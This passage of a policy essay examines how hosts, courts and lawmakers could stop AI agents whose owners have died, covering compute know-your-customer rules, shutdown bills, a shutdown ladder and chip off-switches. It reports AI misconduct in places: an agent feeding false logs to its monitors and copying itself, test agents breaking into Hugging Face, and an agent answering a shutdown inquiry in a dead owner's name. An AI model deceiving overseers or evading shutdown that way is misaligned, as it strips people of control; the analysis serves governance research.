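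| Record keeper | Keeping data on customers and their use, much of which providers already collect for billing | An investigator could find out who set up the agent |
| Verifier | Checking identity, the type of work, the amount of computing and, if possible, code and data | The identity on file is correct, but its owner is dead |
| Enforcer | Refusing, limiting or withdrawing service | The host can suspend the account, but may be unable to single out the agent |

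Record keeping is the easiest requirement to extend to small customers. The host would do little more than keep data it already has, and the records would give an executor or an injured tenant somewhere to start. They wouldn't prevent harm, though, because people consult them only after something has gone wrong.

Security works less well because part of it depends on the customer. Heim and colleagues describe a division of labor in which the provider protects the building, the machines and the network, while the customer protects its own data and controls who has access. When the customer dies, its share of the work stops. If someone finds a flaw in the letting firm's mail software, AWS will still guard the data center, but anyone who knows about the flaw can attack the firm's server. An intruder could then take over an agent that has access to a bank account. This is one of the better arguments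 for treating an unsupervised agent as a risk before it misbehaves, and it applies to any neglected server.

Verification was not designed to find agents whose customers are gone. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that providers could probably recognize large training runs and large-scale use of models from data they already collect, but could not check the details of a workload without seeing the customer's code or data. They judged it highly feasible to cut off an account but, for the same reason, impossible to cut off one particular model's deployment without that access. The letting firm's program does little computing of its own because the model runs at another company, so from outside it could look like a small online shop.

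Several of the proposal's ideas would suit a modest duty. Providers could make spot checks on less risky customers and reserve continuous monitoring for riskier ones. They could switch off one workload or reduce a customer's computing before closing the account. But the proposal leaves out small customers. Heim and colleagues defend this partly on privacy grounds, because data protection law is less strict about information on companies than on individuals. That defense doesn't apply to the letting firm, whose server holds tenants' names, debts and repair requests.

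### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to verify who their customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require something similar of companies that rent out AI computing. The requirement would apply to customers whose total calculations exceeded a threshold, and providers could work out that total from the chip-hours they bill for. Providers would gather information on those customers, look for fraud, keep records and report any customers who matched high-risk profiles set by the government. The government would revise the threshold as training methods improved.

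Egan and Heim designed the scheme to catch the development of powerful models, and their paper leaves out questions about running finished models at scale. A rough calculation shows how far the letting firm is from being covered. President Biden's executive order on AI, also from October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. At 100 billion operations a second, the firm's server would take more than 30 million years to reach it. Most of the agent's computation happens at the model provider, but even if that came to a generous 10^18 operations a day, reaching the threshold would take over 250,000 years.

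A threshold low enough to include this agent would include almost everyone who rents a server. Hosts would have to check millions of people instead of a handful of AI developers, which would mean far more work and far more personal data in their files.

Egan and Heim come much closer to the problem in a footnote, where they point out that the customers using a lot of computing could include AI agents, for example one that behaves like a computer worm and looks for machines to copy itself onto. They say providers should therefore make sure that their customers are "legitimate legal entities". This check would catch an agent that opened an account under an invented name, but not one whose owners opened a genuine account and then died. If the letting firm is a company, it may well still exist in law, in which case it would pass the check.

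Identity checks show who is responsible for an account at the time of the check. A host has to ask again to find out whether that person is still there. Legislators could require this, but repeated confirmation is a separate proposal, and most of its difficulties have little to do with identity.

### What lawmakers have tried

California nearly required large computing firms to be able to shut down the resources their customers use for AI models. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models, in August 2024. The bill covered operators of computing clusters, which it defined as groups of machines on a fast network capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to collect the customer's identity and payment details, assess whether the customer intended to train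 such a model, and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down all resources used to train or run models under the customer's control.

This clause would not have helped with the letting firm's agent. It covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars to train, and the firm only calls a model that somebody else controls. The clause also required operators to have a switch but set no rules for when to use it, so an operator could have complied fully without ever turning anything off.

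Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous. His criticism applies fairly well to agents whose customers are gone, because an agent's size doesn't show whether anyone is in charge of it. SB 53, the law California adopted a year later, places its safety duties on developers of frontier models and none on cluster operators.

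In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little computing they used, and report those who trained certain large AI models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record keeping and verification to domestic customers, but only at frontier scale. The federal rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The department could still finalize the identity checks, because they also rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation left in place. Even then, a host that checked the letting firm's owners when they opened the account would have had accurate details for two people who later died.

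Export controls have gone furthest in making data centers find out who is using an account. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, switched from presuming refusal to case-by-case review for exports of some advanced chips to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The company receiving the chips must run know-your-customer checks to keep out unauthorized remote users. The exporter must list remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent company is based in, any of eight places, including China, Iran and Russia.

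A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips remotely in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

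The US government is willing to make a host's business depend on who is really using its machines, and to require the host to look past the account holder to the parent company. Supporters of a duty can fairly cite this when hosts say that they only rent out machines. But the November rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, which a host can usually look up and which seldom changes. The rule also does not apply to small users, and it serves national security, for which governments accept burdens that they might not accept for the sake of a few tenants.

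### What hosts are liable for now

American courts have been moving away from holding service providers responsible for what their customers do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the Islamic State, whose supporters used their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that the companies had not knowingly given the attackers substantial help by offering everybody the same service and failing to remove some users. It also found that the companies had no duty to cut off customers after learning that they used the service illegally, though it accepted that such a duty might exist in other situations.

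In March 2026 the Court went further in a copyright case, *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had won a billion-dollar jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving subscribers after repeated reports of illegal music downloads. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Court overturned the verdict because Cox had not intended the infringement. A provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it encourages the infringement or offers a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, points out that appeals courts had allowed claims for over 50 years against those who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

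All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two rejected the majority's reasoning. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that this reasoning lets providers serve every infringer "without fear of liability and without lifting a finger to prevent infringement".

If courts reasoned in the same way about agents, a host could read a letter reporting the deaths of the letting firm's owners, leave the server on and owe the tenants nothing. That would extend both rulings, since one concerned an anti-terrorism statute and the other copyright, and an ordinary negligence claim might go differently. Liability for someone else's wrong also requires that another person committed one, a difficulty neither case raised. If an agent sends a false eviction notice months after its owners died, it is doubtful whether any person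 did wrong at that moment, and the agent itself can't be sued. A legislature that wanted to hold hosts to account would do better to give them their own duty to suspend agents under stated conditions than to make them share the blame of a principal who no longer exists.

Nothing in *Cox* prevents Congress from imposing a duty on hosts by statute. The majority observed that when Congress wants one party to answer for another's conduct, it usually says so in a statute.

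US copyright law already offers a possible model for such a duty. As Ochoa describes it, a company that hosts users' material avoids liability if it removes infringing items promptly after a proper notice and has a policy of terminating repeat infringers. It does not have to monitor its service or search for infringements. Courts have required knowledge of specific infringements, because if a general awareness that some users break the law were enough, the company would have to search. A similar rule for agents would require a host to act on a credible report about a particular account, without requiring it to search the others.

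The pattern works only if providers would otherwise face liability. Sotomayor worried that after *Cox* internet providers have little reason to maintain their policies on repeat infringers, because they no longer need the protection. A safe harbor would likewise give hosts of unsupervised agents little reason to act unless legislators also penalized them for ignoring a report.

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach to illegal material generally. A host is exempt from liability for information a customer stores with it as long as it doesn't know of anything illegal, and it must act promptly once it does. For damages claims, it also loses the exemption if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. The Act forbids governments to impose a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or search for signs of illegal activity.

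A report that the letting firm's owners are dead would not remove the exemption, because neither dying nor leaving software running is illegal. It is also unclear whether the exemption, which is for stored information, covers an agent's actions, such as writing and sending an email or making a payment. A law that made hosts search customers' servers for abandoned agents would probably conflict with the monitoring ban. A law that made them confirm that an account holder is still reachable might not, because it concerns the customer rather than the content.

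### Why hosts might cut off harmless agents

Critics of liability say it makes intermediaries too cautious. Lichtman and Posner discuss versions of this objection from the legal scholars Neal Katyal and Assaf Hamdani. An internet provider earns little from any one subscriber, so if it has to pay for what subscribers do, it will drop the risky ones, including many who would never have caused harm.

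Some invented figures show how this could happen to small agents. Say the letting firm pays its server host 1,460 dollars a year, of which 20%, or 292 dollars, is profit. The law makthe host pay for any damage by an unsupervised agent, and the average claim is 50,000 dollars. If one small customer in a thousand has such an agent, the expected cost is 50 dollars per customer, which the host can cover by raising its prices slightly. But among customers who haven't signed in for three months, the share might be one in a hundred. The expected cost for each of them is then 500 dollars, more than the profit, so it makes business sense for the host to close all their accounts. That cuts off 99 supervised agents for every unsupervised one, including some that work so well their owners never need to sign in.

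Lichtman and Posner think the objection is overdrawn. Every seller in a competitive market earns little from a marginal customer, and that is no reason to exempt restaurants from health inspections. They worry more that subscribers, when deciding whether the service is worth its price, don't fully consider how their presence online benefits other people, such as friends and shops. They would address this with a tax break or a subsidy and keep the liability. They add that viruses also drive people off the internet, and do so indiscriminately, whereas a provider facing liability can charge more to customers who look risky.

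The last point applies less well to abandoned agents. A subscriber who pays more for being careless can learn to be careful, but a dead customer can't respond to a higher price, and a living one would be charged for habitually not signing in. A subsidy would also be an awkward way to help the tenants, who benefit from the agent but aren't the host's customers, because the state would be paying a cloud company to keep the boilers in three flats repaired.

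Spier and Van Loo (2025) make a newer case for holding online platforms liable. They argue that liability doesn't inevitably have harmful chilling effects, and that defenders of immunity have overlooked the money platforms make from bad actors and the automated monitoring platforms can now use. The point about money applies to hosts, which earn it from abandoned agents. But automated monitoring only helps if there is something harmful to detect, and an agent that quietly pays its plumbers shows little sign of harm.

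The objection is therefore a good one against strict liability, under which a host pays for the damage however careful it was. It has less force against a duty to follow set steps. A law could require a host that receives credible evidence of a customer's death or dissolution to write to every contact on file, wait a fixed period, suspend the agent if nobody replies, and keep its data. A host that followed the steps would owe no damages for the agent's actions, and so would have no reason to close quiet accounts in advance. Google's procedure for projects whose owners don't respond already includes most of this and takes about a week. Whether the law should also protect a host that suspends an agent by mistake is harder to settle, because somebody still bears the loss the suspension causes.

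Such a duty would miss many agents because it depends on somebody sending a report. The letting firm's tenants don't know that the owners are dead, and an executor who did know might never have heard of the agent. The duty would also attract false reports. A rival firm could tell the host that the owners had died, hoping to shut down their bookings for a week. Asking for a death certificate or a company register entry would deter most false reports, and a living customer could end the process by answering the host's message. But the letting firm's agent reads the firm's mail and could answer too, so the law would have to require a reply that only a person can give.

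## The view that hosts should act only on a public order

Under a legal duty, the host would still have to judge whether the letting firm's owners were dead and whether a reply to its messages came from a person. A third view gives that judgment to a court or government agency, which would decide whether an agent has lost its principal and must stop. The host would carry out any order.

Hosts now cut off accounts that attack other computers or don't pay, which makes everybody else safer. A strict version of this view, which would forbid hosts to suspend any agent without an order, is therefore hard to defend. A more plausible version lets hosts keep those contract powers and requires an order only when the sole reason for stopping an agent is that nobody supervises it.

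Courts decide whether somebody has died and who may act for the estate. A probate judge can look at a death certificate, hear from relatives and appoint an administrator, while a support engineer at a cloud company has an email address and a billing record. An order would also protect the host, which might have to answer to the owners if it suspended the server by mistake on its own judgment. If a court had ordered the suspension, the owners' complaint would mostly be against the court. One order could also name both of the letting firm's hosts, so that the server and the model stopped on the same day.

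Some supporters would also worry about private power. A few companies run much of the world's rented computing, and letting them close any account that seems to lack a supervisor would give them an excuse to drop customers they dislike. Anthropic made a related argument after the US Commerce Department ordered it, in June 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. As Perez recounts, Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The United States has no such process, so the order rested on export-control powers.

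### Seven binding stops in forty instruments

Perez looked for stopping powers in forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Most of the seven apply to a service or its use. California's law, for instance, requires a provider to revoke the license of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Only three apply to a system in operation, and none of the seven mentions the servers an agent runs on, their processors or their power supply.

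The three that apply to a running system would do little about the letting firm's agent. Under the EU's AI Act, whoever uses a high-risk system must suspend it if they find a risk, and the person overseeing it must have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority has the power to press it. At the letting firm, the user and the overseer are both dead, and rent collection isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses anyway.

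Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government with no institution to support it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities most completely. It requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident and lets the competent agency require a temporary suspension or a recall.

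Nothing the letting firm's agent does would obviously meet either test. The most likely physical harm in the case is a tenant being left without heating in January, and shutting down the agent would increase that risk.

Perez counts only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, and says the count is probably incomplete even for those. It leaves out older and more general powers the state could still use, such as a court's power to issue an injunction. But it does show that lawmakers writing rules for AI have mostly not thought about hosts. They have also tended to let the regulated company judge whether it has crossed the threshold for stopping. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that don't depend on the company's own assessment, the Korean one and a transitional rule in Vietnam. This reliance on self-assessment supports the case for a public decision, particularly where the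 company earns money from the account it is assessing.

### An emergency order addressed to hosts

To fill the gap, Perez proposes legislation that would let the agency overseeing a system issue orders to the companies that control its infrastructure. These companies could include compute providers and firms that host models or run the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency could act only where necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Its order would have to identify the activity to be stopped, limit the disruption to other users, and give reasons. It would also have to state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the operator has met them. The order would expire after a short period fixed by law unless the agency showed again that it was needed. Anyone affected could get a prompt review.

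Two further requirements deal with carrying out the order. The first is an interruption plan, drawn up before deployment, that binds every company whose help is needed, because no single company controls every place where an agent can be halted. The second is that each company verify that a stop command is genuine and that its sender has the authority to give it. Perez points out that a system which obeys anyone who plausibly asks is as easy to hijack as to halt. Hosts face this risk too. In 2021, hackers posing as police used forged emergency requests to obtain customer data from Apple and Meta, and a rival of the letting firm could try a forged shutdown order.

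Perez wants binding orders because voluntary cooperation is fragile. The Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, and containing it required help from antivirus companies, internet service providers and the firms that register domain names, none of which had to take part. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

The proposal would need changes before it suited an agent without a principal. Its trigger excludes the letting firm's agent, which threatens no serious or imminent harm. It is also unclear which agency oversees software that collects rent. The expiry date sensibly protects a living customer but causes trouble when the customer is dead. Suppose an agency did get the agent stopped for 14 days and required the operator to correct a fault before restarting it. No operator exists to correct it, so on day 15 the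 host would have to either restart an agent that nobody supervises or keep it off without authority.

Lawmakers could solve this by letting an order last until an identified person takes responsibility for the agent. They would then need another safeguard against mistakes, since tenants and heirs may not know there is an order to challenge. Probate courts sometimes appoint a lawyer to represent heirs nobody has found, and a court could do the same here.

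### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the government the power to stop AI systems that are running. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is its only cosponsor.

The bill applies to a company that operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others, for example through a programming interface or a hosted service. Together, the company and its affiliates must also have taken in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards,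 so officials could change the thresholds without a new law.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down entirely. They would also have to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use that they or the Secretary had identified as risky.

The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. The bill defines four kinds:

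- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or 100 million dollars of economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

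Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check that confirmation. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to 20 million dollars a day, ten times the maximum for other violations of the Act.

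A company would have 48 hours to ask theRetary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. The bill gives the company's customers neither option. The letting firm would be entitled at most to a notice, sent to the mailbox that its agent reads.

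A firm that only rents out servers falls outside the bill. AWS and Google also sell access to large models and might be covered for that part of their business, but an order would then apply only to the model. The letting firm's model provider could well be covered, so the power might extend to the agent's model but not to the server it runs on.

Even then, there would be no incident to justify an order, because the agent is pursuing exactly the goals its owners gave it. If it lost every rent payment from three flats at 1,200 dollars a month each, it would take more than 2,300 years to cause 100 million dollars of damage. The concealment clause comes closest to applying, since it sets no minimum harm. If the agent answered its host's inquiry in a dead owner's name, officials could argue that it had hidden something from a shutdown mechanism. That reading would stretch a clause plainly written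 for far more powerful systems, and somebody would first have to notice the deception.

Perez criticizes the bill because it applies only after an incident is complete and sets no time limit on orders or conditions for resuming. The missing time limit might help with an abandoned agent, because a host would not have to switch it back on by default.

### Three other bills in Congress

Three broader proposals compete with the Kill Switch Act, and none of the four is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

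| Bill | Who would bear the duties | Power to stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that run and sell access to very large models | Homeland Security orders after an incident | Referred to a House subcommittee |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Commerce Department can block releases and issue emergency halting orders | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Frontier developers | Developers need approval before releasing a model | Introduced in the Senate |
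| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Government can block dangerous models | House bill from July, since revised |

The SAFE AI Act has the clearest emergency power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, says the bill would provide authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". According to Hashim and colleagues, halting orders would be available almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the original FRONTIER Act would set requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments based on the developer's size. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

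These accounts describe duties for the companies that develop frontier models and none for firms that rent out servers. California's vetoed SB 1047 went further by including a shutdown requirement for computing clusters. One part of the SAFE AI Act could still affect small agents indirectly, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That liability would give a developer a reason to care whether anybody was supervising the letting firm's agent, but it would also give the developer, like a liable host, a reason to drop harmless customers.

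None of the bills is likely to become law soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

### Six rungs from monitoring to the power grid

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) ask what US authorities could do about an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They arrange the possible responses in a ladder, where each step is generally less precise and more costly than the one before, so cutting the electricity comes last. The right-hand column applies their ladder to the letting firm.

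| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail | The letting firm's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | The deployer is dead |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection or revoking of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials nobody knows about | The server host can disconnect it |
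| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run where the developer has no control | The model provider can refuse its requests |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Would stop many other customers |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | One missed connection is enough, and legal powers are untested or unsuitable | Would stop many other customers |
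| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power, or computing abroad | Out of all proportion |

Cloud providers act voluntarily on the second rung. Data center operators come in on the fourth, and Colgan and colleagues note that a court order could overcome an operator's refusal but would take time. They conclude that if private firms won't act, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. Cutting power is a weak fallback, and neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast. Someone would have to find the right building, and on-site generators kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

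In the report's main example, as with an abandoned agent, no one is supervising what the agent actually does. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship. The firm still exists, but its monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent feeds it false logs. The data center, like the letting firm's hosts, has a genuine customer who pays on time.

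Colgan and colleagues distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary failure partly because in the latter two cases officials can order an owner to act. An abandoned agent may be working perfectly and still have no such owner, so a court would have to direct any order about it to a host from the start.

Colgan and colleagues also criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. That criticism matters a great deal for a data center full of specialized chips, but much less for one rented server. A host can stop the letting firm's server in a few minutes without contacting the electricity company. At that scale, the problem is indeed the lack of someone with the authority and a reason to ask the host to stop it.

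### Court orders against machines without a known controller

American courts have already ordered infrastructure companies to act against botnets whose controllers nobody could name. A botnet is a network of ordinary people's computers that criminals have infected and control remotely.

In February 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a botnet that sent enormous amounts of spam, as 27 "John Does" in a federal court in Virginia. It asked the judge to act without warning them so that they couldn't move their operation first. The judge granted a temporary order the same day. The order required VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, to disable 277 domains through which the botnet received instructions. VeriSign had done nothing wrong and wasn't a defendant. Microsoft then had to try to notify the domains' registrants, many of whom had given addresses in China. Nobody appeared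 in court to defend the case, and Microsoft eventually obtained ownership of the domains.

The Coreflood case in April 2011 went further. Coreflood was software that recorded what people typed and stole their banking passwords, and it had infected an estimated two million computers. The US government sued 13 unknown defendants for fraud and illegal interception, and seized five command servers and 29 domains. A federal court in Connecticut also let the government run a substitute server. When infected computers contacted it for instructions, the server sent a command that stopped Coreflood. The program started again whenever a computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command. Within about ten days, requests from computers in the United States had fallen by almost 90%. The government asked the computers' owners for written consent before deleting the software.

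These cases answer one doubt about the public-order view. A court can act without first finding an agent's principal, and it can direct an order at a company in the middle that has broken no law. It can also keep the order narrow, as the Virginia court did by listing domains, and require attempts to notify the absent party.

The botnet cases are weaker precedents for stopping an agent that does no harm. The botnets committed crimes every day, which gave Microsoft and the government well-established grounds to sue. The letting firm's agent commits no fraud and intercepts nothing. It would be hard to show a judge that it had broken any law, unless a legislature had first made it unlawful to leave an agent running without a supervisor.

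### How quickly an order can take effect

Assembling the evidence takes up most of the time needed to get an order. The Waledac order took less than a day to get, but only after months of investigation, and Coreflood had existed for nearly a decade before the government moved against it.

A public order could come too late to stop some agents. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), covering the Brown report, explains that a court might eventually order a data center disconnected, but that a rogue agent could copy itself in the meantime. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped a break-in by OpenAI's test agents without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, nobody could have written an order naming the right target.

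OpenAI has since moved in the opposite direction from a public hearing. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Governments can also act quickly when they already know which company to contact. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June directive. The government gained that speed by forgoing a public explanation, and it disclosed no specific national-security finding.

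The slowness of public orders is a much weaker objection to the moderate version of the view than to the strict one. Under the moderate version, a host has a contractual ground to suspend an agent that breaks into hospital systems at once, without waiting for a judge. Most of the remaining agents, whose only problem is that nobody supervises them, can be left running until a court decides. If the letting firm's agent earns nothing, its money will run out in 50 days, possibly before a court hears the case. If it covers its costs from commission, it will still be running in three months, so an order that takes that long will still be useful.

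For cases in between, lawmakers could let a host freeze an agent briefly while officials decide. British law treats suspicious bank payments in a similar way. A bank that suspects money laundering reports it to the National Crime Agency and asks for consent to go ahead with the payment. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank may treat that as consent. If the agency refuses, it generally has another 31 days to act, which a court can extend. A similar rule for agents would leave the final decision to public authorities without requiring the host to keep a suspicious agent running in the meantime. It would also stop the boiler repairs for a week or more because of a suspicion alone.

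### Who would ask for an order

People harmed by a botnet had good reason to go to court, but the letting firm's tenants have not been harmed. They and the heirs are no more likely to ask a court for an order than to send a host a report. The agent's hosts have little incentive to seek an order, because they would have to pay lawyers and would lose a customer. Another company might report the agent if it caused a nuisance, but the agent pays its plumbers on time, so they have little reason to complain.

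AI legislation does little to help outsiders start the process. Perez finds that in almost every instrument, the evidence that can lead to a stop comes from the regulated firm, and that bystanders lack the role that older safety laws give them. Anyone can press the emergency button on an escalator, for example. Under the EU's AI Act, a person can complain to a market surveillance authority about an infringement, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

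Public bodies that deal with ownerless property are better candidates. Many American counties have a public administrator, who takes charge of estates when no relative or executor will. In England and Wales, a dissolved company's property generally passes to the Crown, and a government office deals with it. Neither was set up to look after software, but both act when an owner is gone, even if no one has done anything wrong.

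This suggests a different kind of order from the one Perez proposes. A probate court could appoint an administrator for the owners' estates, and if the owners held the hosting accounts personally, the administrator could tell the hosts to stop. If the accounts belonged to a company, the administrator could use the owners' shares to appoint a new director, who could do the same. This would require no new power over AI. The agent would also have a principal again, who could instead decide to keep it running until somebody else had taken over the repairs.

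Requiring a public order would be expensive. A lawyer would use up the business account's 600 dollars within a few hours, so the estate would need other assets or the public would have to pay. There could also be many cases. Suppose a host has ten million small accounts and one in ten thousand runs an agent whose customer is gone. Courts or agencies would have to deal with 1,000 agents for that host alone. They could group the simple cases, as the Virginia court did with 277 domains, but they would still have to check each customer separately, because they could be wrong about one owner's death even if they were right about the others.

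An administrator also has to learn that the agent exists. Public administrators usually hear about deaths from hospitals, coroners and landlords, who would have no reason to mention a 4-dollar server. Unless hosts report accounts that seem to have lost their customers, administrators would learn about these agents only by chance. Requiring those reports would put part of the duty back on the hosts.

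### Hosts in other countries

A court can compel a company only if it has jurisdiction over it. The Waledac order worked even though many of the registrants appeared to be in China, because every .com address depends on a registry in Virginia. No single company controls all rented servers in that way. If the letting firm's owners had chosen a small host in another country, the host could ignore an American judge's order. A formal request through the other country's courts could take months, and those courts might see no reason to interfere with an account that is paid up and breaks no local law.

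Courts can reach large hosts more easily. An American court can generally order AWS to stop a server in Frankfurt because it has power over the company, although German law might give the customer a claim if AWS obeys. Companies that operate in many countries would also receive orders from many governments, some of which would use a power meant for abandoned agents to stop software run by exiles or journalists. If a host promised to obey every public order, its customers would lose the protection from arbitrary suspension that is one of the main reasons for requiring such orders. The host would have to decide which authorities to recognize, for example by requiring an order from a court where the customer lives or where the server is.

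When a court cannot reach the server host, an order to the model provider can sometimes work instead. Suppose the letting firm's program ran abroad but called a model in California. A California court could order the provider to refuse the program's requests, which would leave the program without new instructions. If the program instead used a freely downloadable model on the same foreign server, the court would have no host it could order to act.

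## The view that hosts should suspend agents whose supervision is not renewed

A contract clause, a legal duty or a court order can stop the letting firm's agent only after somebody learns that its owners are dead and tells the right company. Supporters of renewal would remove that step by allowing an agent to run only while an identified person kept confirming that they supervised it. If the confirmations stopped, the host would suspend the agent without needing to know why.

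The host wouldn't have to examine a death certificate or guess from usage data whether anyone was there, and the tenants wouldn't have to report anything. Perez cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that AI agents may end up like space junk unless rules settle "under what authority to turn them off". Renewal offers an answer, because the customer agrees at the start that permission to run will end on a set date.

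The drawback is that every living customer has to keep answering, and some will forget.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers have worked out the idea in most detail for AI chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, includes a proposal to give each chip an operating license. The chip would work only while it held a valid key, which its manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The issuer could stop renewing keys for chips that a company had obtained in breach of export controls. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version in which each license is a small file that allows one chip a set number of clock cycles. The chip counts the cycles it uses and halts when it runs out, unless it has another license stored.

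In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the check across thousands of tiny circuits on each chip, so that a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the rest. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip's use. The authorizer signs a license valid only for that number, and the circuit verifies the signature and adds to its allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip is switched on and falls with every operation. At zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work. Petrie suggests making licenses last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't halt chips in legitimate use.

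Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch", also the name of the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. Chips need one because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline machines in unknown places. But a host can already stop the letting firm's server, and a lapsed renewal would give it a reason to do so.

Other work on chips describes gentler ways to handle a lapse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility of allowing a basic set of safe actions without a license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests letting a chip with an expired license run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. A host could likewise limit what an agent may do as a first step before stopping it.

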